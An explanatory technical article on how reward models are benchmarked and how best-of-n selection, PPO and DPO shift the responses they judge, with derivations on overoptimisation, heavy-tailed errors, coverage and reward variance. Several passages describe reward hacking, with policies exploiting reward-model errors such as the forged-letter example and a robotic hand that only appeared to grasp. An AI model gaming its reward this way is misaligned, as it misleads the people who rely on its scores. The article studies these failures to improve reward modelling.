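# Reward Model Benchmarks and the Outputs of Optimised Policies: How Search and DPO Shift What Is Judged

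## What is a reward model tested on, and what does it judge in use?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number that estimates how good a person would find the response. Developers use reward models to shape language models, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a language model's responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores. The reward model stands in for the people because training produces too many responses for them to judge. The language model that writes the responses is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

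Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of stored responses before using it. It then scores different responses, which tend to become less like the test responses as the policy trains.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Many later projects followed the recipe from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with a GPT-3 model that they had already fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. They removed the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into word predictions, and trained the network to output a single number. For the training data, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine responses give 36 comparisons.

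To get from comparisons to scores one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality $r(x,y)$, and that a person picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \text{with } \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give even odds. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of being preferred and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

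$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the collected pairs, with $y_w$ the response that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. The pairs also constrain scores only for the kinds of response that labellers compared. For other kinds, the network's score is an extrapolation.

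### Accuracy and the first RewardBench

The standard measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of test pairs on which it scores the better response higher. Random guessing gets 50%. The highest achievable accuracy is harder to determine when human opinions decide which response is better, because people disagree. In the InstructGPT project, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training set about as well as one labeller predicts another, with 72.4% accuracy, and those of a held-out group with 69.6%.

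Accuracy also depends on how far apart the two responses are in quality. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its Llama 2 chat models, grouped pairs by how strongly the labeller preferred one response and found higher accuracy on pairs with a clear winner than on near-ties. An accuracy figure therefore reflects both the reward model and the pairs it was tested on.

The first public benchmark for reward models tried to get away from noisy opinions. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, assembled just under 3,000 prompts, each with one "chosen" and one "rejected" response, and looked for pairs where a checkable reason such as a bug or a wrong fact makes one response better. They took most of the prompts from existing evaluation sets and checked pairs by hand. The responses had various origins:

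| Part of the benchmark | Pairs | Typical chosen response | Typical rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 Chat 70B or Tülu 2 70B | Alpaca 7B, Guanaco 13B or the older OpenAI model Davinci003 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | An answer to the instruction as given | An answer to a similar but different instruction |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal by GPT-3.5 of a dangerous request | Harmful text from an uncensored version of Mistral 7B |
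| Reasoning | 1,431 | Working code, or a reference solution to a maths problem | The same code with a bug, or a wrong solution by a fine-tuned GPT-4 |

The Safety part also includes 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, where the refusal is the wrong answer. Another part reuses test sets from earlier preference datasets and has half weight in the overall score.

Some of these comparisons are easy. In the simplest Chat subset, the chosen responses come from a model that won 97.7% of its comparisons on the source leaderboard, and the rejected ones come from a model that won 26.5%. Others are fine-grained, such as the code pairs, which often differ by one or two tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The best open reward model in the 2024 paper scored 89.0 overall, 96.9 on Chat and 76.8 on Chat Hard. These scores are now out of date, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik,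 Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that models score about 20 points lower on the newer benchmark.

Every response in RewardBench existed before anyone tested a reward model on it, so nothing in the benchmark depends on the policy a developer later trains. Ai2's *RewardBench* launch post lists the correlation between reward-model scores and the performance of the resulting policies as future work, and Lambert and colleagues name it among the benchmark's limitations.

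### Three uses of a reward signal

Best-of-$n$ selection is the simplest use of a reward model. The policy generates $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters don't change, but the selected responses have a different distribution from the ones the policy generates.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The adjusted policy then writes the next batch. Developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the starting point, which gives the KL-regularised objective:

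$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the initial policy. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits), and $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The first reason holds only if the reward model is accurate near the initial policy, which a benchmark of other models' responses cannot establish.

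The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy, by this standard, multiplies the initial probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. PPO only approximates this solution, but the formula gives the direction of travel.

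Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims to optimise the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains the policy on preference pairs, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to dispreferred ones, with a loss that Rafailov and colleagues derive from the solution above. In their recipe, the reference model generates both responses in each pair, though they note that practitioners would like to reuse public datasets generated by other models. Basic DPO does not use a reward model to score new samples during training. The reward signal comes from the people or systems that labelled the pairs beforehand, and the trained policy has an implicit reward based on the ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's.

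### Three distributions of responses

Discussions of reward-model quality often fail to distinguish between three sets of responses: those in the benchmark, those the initial policy generates, and those the optimised policy generates. For best-of-n, the third set contains the responses the reward model selects.

Suppose a benchmark pairs the prompt "Who wrote *Middlemarch*, and when did it first appear?" with two stored responses. One gives George Eliot and 1871, and the other gives Charlotte Brontë and 1847. The reward model scores the Eliot response higher, so it gets the item right.

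When the initial policy answers the same question a thousand times, nearly all the answers name Eliot in a sentence or two, most with the right year and some a year or two out. Ranking these answers against each other requires finer distinctions than ranking the stored pair. About one answer in a thousand runs to five paragraphs under headings, quotes a letter that Eliot never wrote, and dates the novel to 1865. Suppose the reward model gives this answer an 8 and all the ordinary answers a 4, because the longer and better-documented response usually won in its training pairs. The error hardly matters at this stage because such answers are so rare. Someone who tested the reward model on 200 fresh samples from the initial policy would have a better than 80% chance of never seeing one.

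Optimisation makes the forged letter much more common. Best-of-n with $n = 1{,}000$ returns it whenever it is among the candidates, which happens about 63% of the time. Under the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective, its share of the policy's answers rises from 0.1% to about 5% at $\beta = 1$ and about 75% at $\beta = 0.5$. The reward model and its benchmark accuracy are the same in all these cases.

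There are therefore two gaps, with different causes. The gap between the stored responses and the initial policy's samples exists before any optimisation because other models wrote the stored responses. *Llama 2* reports that Meta's reward models did best on test sets that Meta had collected from its own chat model, which is some evidence that this gap matters. But those test sets presumably shared Meta's labelling instructions as well as its model's style, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. A developer can narrow this gap by building test pairs from the initial policy's own samples.

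The reward model itself creates a gap between the initial and the optimised policy, because the policy moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including its mistakes. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) treats judging the policy as a prediction problem with exponential weights, because the reward model is fitted on data from the reference policy but its usefulness depends on the regions that the optimised policy emphasises. An error on a rare response can therefore have a very large weight in use even if it barely affects the accuracy figure.

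The reward model's training pairs are another set of responses, most of them similar to the initial policy's outputs. Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their comparisons from supervised policies and some from policies already trained with PPO. They suggest collecting new comparisons from the current best policy, which shifts the training data toward the responses that policy produces.

Drift doesn't have to ruin a reward model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) followed a small policy through 100 steps of reinforcement learning against a learned judge, with an answer key for every sample. Across 25,600 samples per run, the judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. The run was short, but it shows that researchers can test a reward model directly on the optimised policy's responses if they have an independent way to tell which responses are good.

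### Gold and proxy reward

Most prompts have no answer key, so people have to judge whether a high-scoring response is good. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) explain that this is expensive because estimating preferences precisely takes many labels, the effects are small, and tracing a curve requires measurements at many levels of optimisation.

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human judges by using a reward model in their place. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score as the true reward, or gold reward. The policy generated pairs of responses, and the response with the higher gold score in each pair counted as preferred. They collected 100,000 such comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.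 The score from one of these smaller models is the proxy reward. They then optimised a policy against the proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model, which was not used in the optimisation. As optimisation continued, the gold reward rose and then fell. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls.

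The setup lets researchers score any response at any time, so Gao and colleagues could run best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples, far more than human labellers could rate. It also lets researchers control exactly how much preference data the proxy is trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses this setup, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons, both with and without label noise.

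The experiment leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want, which Gao and colleagues call their main limitation. A labeller who doesn't check sources may well prefer the *Middlemarch* answer with the forged letter. A gold model trained on such labellers' preferences would also score that answer highly, and the result would count as a success. Gao and colleagues cite an older case in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

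Gao and colleagues also warn that their results may not transfer because the reward models may be too similar to one another. The gold and proxy models share the GPT-3 architecture, and comparing them can't reveal a mistake that both make. If such mistakes are common, the experiments understate how far the proxy would diverge from human judgement. The labels are also unrealistically consistent, since the gold model never contradicts itself, whereas the InstructGPT labellers disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs.

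The gold model may also be unreliable on unfamiliar responses. It too learned from a limited set of comparisons, so under heavy optimisation it is extrapolating along with the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which rates its trained policies with a learned gold judge, cautions that the judge's preferences can change with its inputs. A fall in gold reward shows that the policy has found responses on which the two models disagree. Only human ratings of those responses can settle which model is closer to human judgement.

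## Why can an accurate reward model still produce a poor policy?

Accuracy counts every misordered test pair equally, no matter how often the optimised policy produces the responses in it. It also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so a policy can still improve very slowly when trained with a reward model that ranks everything correctly.

### How far an error rate carries over

Fix a prompt, and call the test distribution $q$ and the optimised policy $\pi$. Let $A$ be the set of responses that the reward model scores badly wrong. Its share of the policy's output is

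$$\pi(A) = \sum_{y\in A} q(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)} \;\le\; C_\infty\, q(A), \qquad C_\infty = \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}.$$

If 1% of test responses are in $A$, and no response is more than five times as likely under the policy as in the test, then at most 5% of the policy's responses are in $A$. We can't safely use a smaller multiplier unless we know where the errors are, because they might all be in the response whose probability has increased by the largest factor. If the policy produces a response that never occurs in the test distribution, the ratio is infinite and the bound is useless.

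We can use the ratio to define coverage precisely by saying that $q$ covers $\pi$ well when $C_\infty$ is small. In the *Middlemarch* example at $\beta = 0.5$, the forged letter becomes about 750 times as common, and the error rate grows by the same factor, which is the most the bound allows.

Benchmarks measure accuracy on pairs, which weakens the guarantee. If the two responses in a pair are drawn independently, the ratio for the pair is the product of their individual ratios and can be as large as $C_\infty^2$. A reward model with 90% accuracy has a 10% error rate, but once the policy has made some responses 2.3 times as likely, the bound allows an error rate as high as 53%, which is worse than guessing.

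The exact solution of the KL-regularised objective can make an output at most $\exp\big((r_{\max}-r_{\min})/\beta\big)$ times as likely as it was under the initial policy. Halving the penalty coefficient $\beta$ squares this limit. If scores range over 4 points, the limit rises from about 55 at $\beta = 1$ to about 3,000 at $\beta = 0.5$.

The largest ratio is a pessimistic summary, because the policy may hardly ever produce the response that attains it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work mainly with an average ratio instead:

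$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The initial policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ now replaces $q$. If the reward model has mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on the initial policy's samples, its average absolute error on the samples of $\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{C^{\pi}\varepsilon^2}$, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. This bound can remain useful when a few ratios are extreme, but the square root makes it looser when the ratios are moderate. With an error rate of 1% and an average ratio $C^{\pi}$ of 4, the bound is 20%, whereas the bound based on the largest ratio is 4% if that ratio is also 4.

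Huang and colleagues also prove that better selection methods can't remove the dependence on coverage. Their result applies to any method that uses the initial policy's samples, their probabilities and the reward model's scores, and to any coverage level $C$ of at least 16 that the initial policy allows. For each such method and level, some combination of gold reward and reward model, with mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$, leaves the method at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ short of a good policy whose average ratio is at most $C$. With a typical error of 0.02 and $C = 400$, the shortfall is 0.1. The ratio here is for the good responses one would like to reach, so a policy can also be poor because the initial policy rarely produces anything better.

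These are worst-case results. A large ratio makes failure possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the policy may be shifting towards responses that the reward model scores correctly. Predicting the actual outcome requires knowing how the reward model's errors relate to response quality.

### Independent noise

The simplest account treats the errors as pure noise. Suppose the test pairs and the policy's candidates come from the same distribution, so that coverage is no problem, and the proxy reward is

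$$r = r^* + z,$$

where the gold reward $r^*$ is normal with variance $\sigma_*^2$ and the noise $z$ is normal with variance $\sigma_z^2$ and independent of $r^*$. The correlation between proxy and gold is then $\rho = \sigma_*/\sqrt{\sigma_*^2+\sigma_z^2}$.

To get the accuracy, draw two responses independently. The difference between their gold rewards and the difference between their proxy rewards are both normal with mean zero, and the correlation between these differences is again $\rho$. After rescaling, write the gold difference as $u$ and the proxy difference as $\rho u + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,v$, with $u$ and $v$ independent standard normal variables. The point $(u,v)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The reward model gets the pair wrong when the two differences have opposite signs, which happens in two opposite wedges of the plane, each with an angle of $\arccos\rho$.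 Together the wedges take up $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of the full circle, so

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

For normal variables there is also a simple rule for the gold reward one should expect at a given proxy reward. Measuring both from their averages,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r^*\mid r\,] = \frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma_*^2+\sigma_z^2}\,r = \rho^2 r.$$

Selecting for a high proxy reward selects for quality and for lucky noise in proportion to their variances, and $\rho^2$ is the share of the gain that is real. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, use the same model but leave the accuracy as an integral, which they evaluate numerically. The closed form makes it easy to go from accuracy to the real share through $\rho = \sin\big(\pi(\text{accuracy}-\tfrac12)\big)$:

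| Accuracy | Correlation $\rho$ | Real share of the proxy gain, $\rho^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 10% |
| 70% | 0.59 | 35% |
| 75% | 0.71 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 65% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 90% |
| 95% | 0.99 | 98% |

With a 75% accurate reward model, a developer who sees the proxy reward rise by 2 points should expect the gold reward to rise by 1. Differences in the middle of the accuracy range matter a great deal, since going from 70% to 80% nearly doubles the share of the proxy gain that also appears in the gold reward.

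The accuracy in this table is for random pairs from the distribution the policy samples. A benchmark with easier pairs gives a higher accuracy for the same reward model. Suppose quality and noise have equal variance, so that accuracy on random pairs is 75%. On pairs whose gold rewards differ by three standard deviations, the same reward model is right 98% of the time. Someone who looked up 98% in the table would conclude that nearly all of the proxy gain is real, when only half of it is. Labeller disagreement has the opposite effect, because wrong labels lower the reward model's measured accuracy.

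With independent normal noise, more proxy reward always means more gold reward on average, however noisy the reward model, because $\rho^2$ is positive. Gao and colleagues prove this for normally distributed gold reward with independent noise that is either normal or bounded. But their experiments show gold reward falling under heavy optimisation, so independent noise can't be the whole explanation. Wen and colleagues also find that gold reward falls for some pairs of proxy and gold models but hardly falls for others of similar accuracy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses "overoptimisation" only for cases where more proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward, and independent normal noise never causes overoptimisation in this stricter sense.

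### Heavy-tailed errors

One possible cause of a fall is a reward model that occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the gold reward and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly, as $x$ grows, than every exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

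Their first theorem assumes only that the proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the initial policy. For any target, however high, and any KL budget above zero, some distribution within the budget has an average proxy reward above the target. The proof picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the probability of a reward above $t$ to $c/t$. The average reward then rises by at least about $c$, and the KL divergence is roughly

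$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U>t)}.$$

If the tail is heavy, this KL divergence goes to zero as $t$ grows. Suppose the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and let $c = 10$. With $t = 1{,}000$, the new policy raises the probability of exceeding $t$ from one in a billion to one in a hundred, and the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. With $t = 100{,}000$, the divergence falls to about 0.0024 nats, and the average reward still rises by more than 10. If the probability of exceeding $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, the divergence would be about 10 nats at either threshold.

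The second case also shows why a KL penalty controls coverage poorly. The rare event becomes $10^{11}$ times as likely, but KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so a huge ratio on a very rare event adds little to it. Huang and colleagues therefore prefer to penalise the $\chi^2$ divergence, which equals $\tfrac12(C^\pi - 1)$ in their definition, so the penalty limits the average ratio directly.

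Kwa and colleagues show that the theorem also applies to language models, because generating text only appends tokens to a string and the reward depends only on the finished string. They also show that a small KL divergence allows only a small change in a light-tailed quantity. So if gold reward is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward but almost no improvement in gold reward. These results do not require the errors to be independent of quality.

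The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may never find one. Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow, with the outcome depending on the training dynamics. A bounded reward rules the problem out, but clipping rewards can distort the goal when some very large rewards are accurate.

They also have a positive result under stronger assumptions. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, $V$ has no upper limit, and $U$ has a continuous distribution, then the gold reward of the best KL-regularised policy grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. The contrast between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors doesn't depend on the KL penalty. Suppose a system keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and $V$ and $X$ are independent. If the error's tail is heavy (in a slightly stronger sense) and sufficiently heavier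 than that of the gold reward, the average gold reward of the kept responses can rise at first, but it returns to its initial value as the threshold increases without limit. If the error's tail instead falls off faster than any exponential and gold reward has no upper limit, the average gold reward grows without limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether reward models have heavy tails in practice, using two fairly small ones, an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. The OpenAssistant model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences from Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the Llama model and gain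 less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the space, so there could still be a heavy tail elsewhere, but the tests give no evidence that heavy tails explain the falls people have seen. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the falls occur because the errors depend on quality.

### Errors that depend on quality or sit where data are thin

A reward model can produce a poor policy even if its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in a footnote, in which the gold reward $V$ is standard normal. When $V$ is between $-1$ and $1$, the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4, so ordinary responses get erratic scores. Outside that range there is no error, so very good responses are scored correctly.

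Working through the numbers gives the following averages for the responses with the highest proxy reward:

| Responses kept | Minimum proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| All | none | 0 |
| Top 37% | 1 | 0.74 |
| Top 14% | 2 | 0.57 |
| Top 5% | 3 | 0.34 |

Gold reward rises and then falls, even without heavy tails or systematic bias. A proxy reward of 3 can come from an excellent response scored accurately or an ordinary one scored too high by chance, and ordinary responses are far more numerous. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of gold reward under extreme selection at 0. With these distributions the limit is 1, because the ordinary responses with the highest gold reward need the smallest error to reach a high proxy reward. Gold reward still stays bounded, as they argue, whereas it would grow without limit if the errors were independent.

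Thin data is one reason real reward models could have errors like these, since a very wrong score for a rare kind of response adds almost nothing to the training loss.

Huang and colleagues show how much this can hurt best-of-n. They assume bounded rewards and a reward model whose mean squared error on the initial policy's samples is at most $\varepsilon^2$, with $\varepsilon$ no larger than $\tfrac14$. For any sufficiently large $n$, they construct a case where the initial policy covers a good policy well, but best-of-n still falls short of that policy by order $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. In this case, the reward model's errors are on responses so rare that best-of-n is likely to sample them only when $n$ is large.

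A response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and an error of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 adds only 0.001 to the mean squared error. But at $n = 1{,}000$, $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$ equals 1, the whole width of the scale. The forged letter is also a rare response with a large error.

The theorem takes the reward model's average error as given and describes what would happen if that error were arranged in the worst possible way. It doesn't require heavy tails, since the rewards are bounded, and it doesn't model how the reward model was trained. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) gives the same warning in its subtitle, "Low training error does not guarantee low regret", where regret means the shortfall from the best achievable policy. Developers can't use these worst-case theorems to determine how close a particular reward model comes to the worst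 case.

### Reward variance and slow learning

A reward model that ranks all responses correctly can also produce a poor policy if training stops after a limited number of steps. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to scores that vary too little. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make an above-average response more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average. If all the responses a policy is likely to write get nearly the same score, each update hardly changes the policy.

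Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the reward variance, which depends on both the reward model and the policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

Suppose one reward model scores three equally likely responses 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.502, 0.500 and 0.498. The two models have the same accuracy on any set of pairs of these responses, but the variance of the first model's scores is 40,000 times larger.

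Their main theorem gives a minimum training time, assuming rewards between $-1$ and $1$, a language model that picks tokens through softmax, and training by exact gradients in infinitely small steps. Raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes at least a constant times $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum tenfold. The bound applies to increases in gold reward as well as proxy reward. The constant depends on response length and on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters, so in principle a network could become sensitive enough during training to make up for low variance.

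A second theorem by Razin and colleagues compares two reward models for a simplified policy in which every response has its own adjustable parameter. For any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to achieve a given gain in gold reward. There is also a reward model that gets almost every pair wrong but with which training achieves the same gain fairly quickly, provided the KL penalty is small. This inaccurate model scores one good response far above all others and ranks the rest in reverse order, and the policy learns to give that response. In the full version of the theorem, the faster and slower reward models can have almost any two levels of accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't determine how fast the policy learns.

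To test this on real language models, they used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward and a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B as the initial policy. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of preference pairs sampled from the initial policy and pairs of other models' responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. ArmoRM labelled all the pairs. A sixth reward model was the gold reward with the gaps between its scores shrunk, which kept the ranking perfect and the variance low. They put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

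| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the initial policy's samples | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of prompts with the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
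| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They trained a policy against each reward model for six epochs with RLOO, a relative of PPO that needs less compute. Training on the squeezed model raised gold reward much more slowly than training on proxies that were wrong on a third of pairs. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, though, gold reward under a proxy levels off sooner than it does when training on the gold reward, and it may start to fall.

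Reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the increase in gold reward after one epoch. Accuracy correlated negatively with that increase, at $-0.28$ on the initial policy's samples and $-0.51$ on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These coefficients come from a handful of reward models, including one built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy's negative correlation partly reflects that choice. The experiment shows that the effect is large enough to matter in ordinary training runs.

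The table also shows distribution shift. The proxy with the best accuracy on UltraFeedback has the worst accuracy on the policy's own samples. Razin and colleagues report that such proxies train policies poorly and tend to cause reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while the gold reward falls. If the errors were independent normal noise, this fall in accuracy from 76.2% to 58.7% would cut the share of the proxy gain that is real from about 54% to about 7%.

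Multiplying every score by 10 doesn't solve the problem, even though it raises the variance a hundredfold. Training estimates the gradient from samples, so multiplying the scores amplifies the noise in the estimate along with the signal. In preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change the pattern.

Because variance depends on the policy, the best reward model can differ from one policy to the next. Razin and colleagues prove this for the simplified policies. They then test it on several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies, using four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the largest increase in gold reward changed with the initial policy, so a single ranking can't identify the best reward model for every policy. The model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward,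 but it was too inaccurate for this to produce a larger rise in gold reward.

Small gaps do not affect best-of-n, because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues give a short proof that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. Among any $n$ candidates, the one with the highest proxy reward also has the highest gold reward, so no other reward model can select a better response. The squeezed model, which made training so slow, would select the same responses as the gold reward.

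The proof requires the reward model to rank every pair the policy might produce correctly, and even a small error rate can greatly weaken the guarantee. For example, a reward model might order all the ordinary *Middlemarch* answers correctly but mistakenly rank the forged letter first. Only about 0.2% of random pairs from the initial policy compare the letter with an ordinary answer, so the model's accuracy is 99.8%, but best-of-1,000 still returns the letter 63% of the time.

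## How does picking the best of many samples change what is judged?

The shift from best-of-$n$ depends only on $n$ and how the reward model ranks the responses, so we can calculate it exactly without training anything.

### The best-of-n distribution

Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a fresh sample from the initial policy scores no higher than the response $y$. A response with $F = 0.9$ scores at least as high as 90% of samples. Suppose for now that no two samples ever get the same score. For $y$ to win, the other $n-1$ candidates must all score lower, which happens with probability $F(y)^{n-1}$, and any of the $n$ candidates could be the winner. The distribution of the winner is therefore

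$$\pi_n(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot n\,F(y)^{n-1}.$$

With $n = 16$, a response at the 99th percentile of scores becomes about 14 times as common, while one at the median becomes about 2,000 times rarer. Every response below the 83rd percentile becomes less common.

The factor $nF^{n-1}$ is largest at $F = 1$, where it equals $n$, so best-of-n can't make any response more than $n$ times as likely as it is under the initial policy. The average ratio $C^{\pi}$ is the integral of $(nF^{n-1})^2$ over $F$ from 0 to 1, which is $n^2/(2n-1)$, or just over $n/2$. By both measures, the initial policy's coverage of the selected responses worsens roughly in proportion to $n$.

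The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor over the selected responses. The winner's quantile has density $nF^{n-1}$ between 0 and 1, and under this density $\log F$ averages $-1/n$. This gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log F] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

or 0.64 nats at $n = 4$, 1.84 at $n = 16$ and 5.91 at $n = 1{,}000$. Neither the prompt nor the reward model appears in the formula. A reward model that puts the responses in an arbitrary fixed order moves the output distribution exactly as far as a perfect one does.

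The formula is exact only without ties. A language model can produce the same short answer many times, and identical answers get identical scores. This makes the divergence smaller, so *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula as an upper bound. For example, if a policy answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, selection can at most make it always give the same answer. The divergence is then $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, even at $n = 1{,}000$. Exact repeats are rare for answers of several paragraphs, so the formula is close. The likelihood ratio is at most $n$ with or without ties.

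### A rare flaw under selection

The *Middlemarch* answer with the forged letter makes up 0.1% of the initial policy's answers and outscores all the others. Suppose a developer tests the reward model on 2,000 fresh samples arranged in 1,000 pairs. On average, two samples will contain the letter and cause the reward model to misjudge at most two pairs, lowering its accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. If the measured accuracy is around 75%, its standard error is about 1.4 points, so nobody would notice the drop.

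Best-of-n returns the letter with probability $1 - 0.999^n$. To see how this affects quality, suppose the reward model ranks every other answer perfectly, the gold rewards of those answers are standard normal, and the letter's gold reward is $-2$.

| $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of returning the letter | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% | 1.02 |
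| 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% | 1.71 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 9.5% | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | nearly 100% | −2.00 |

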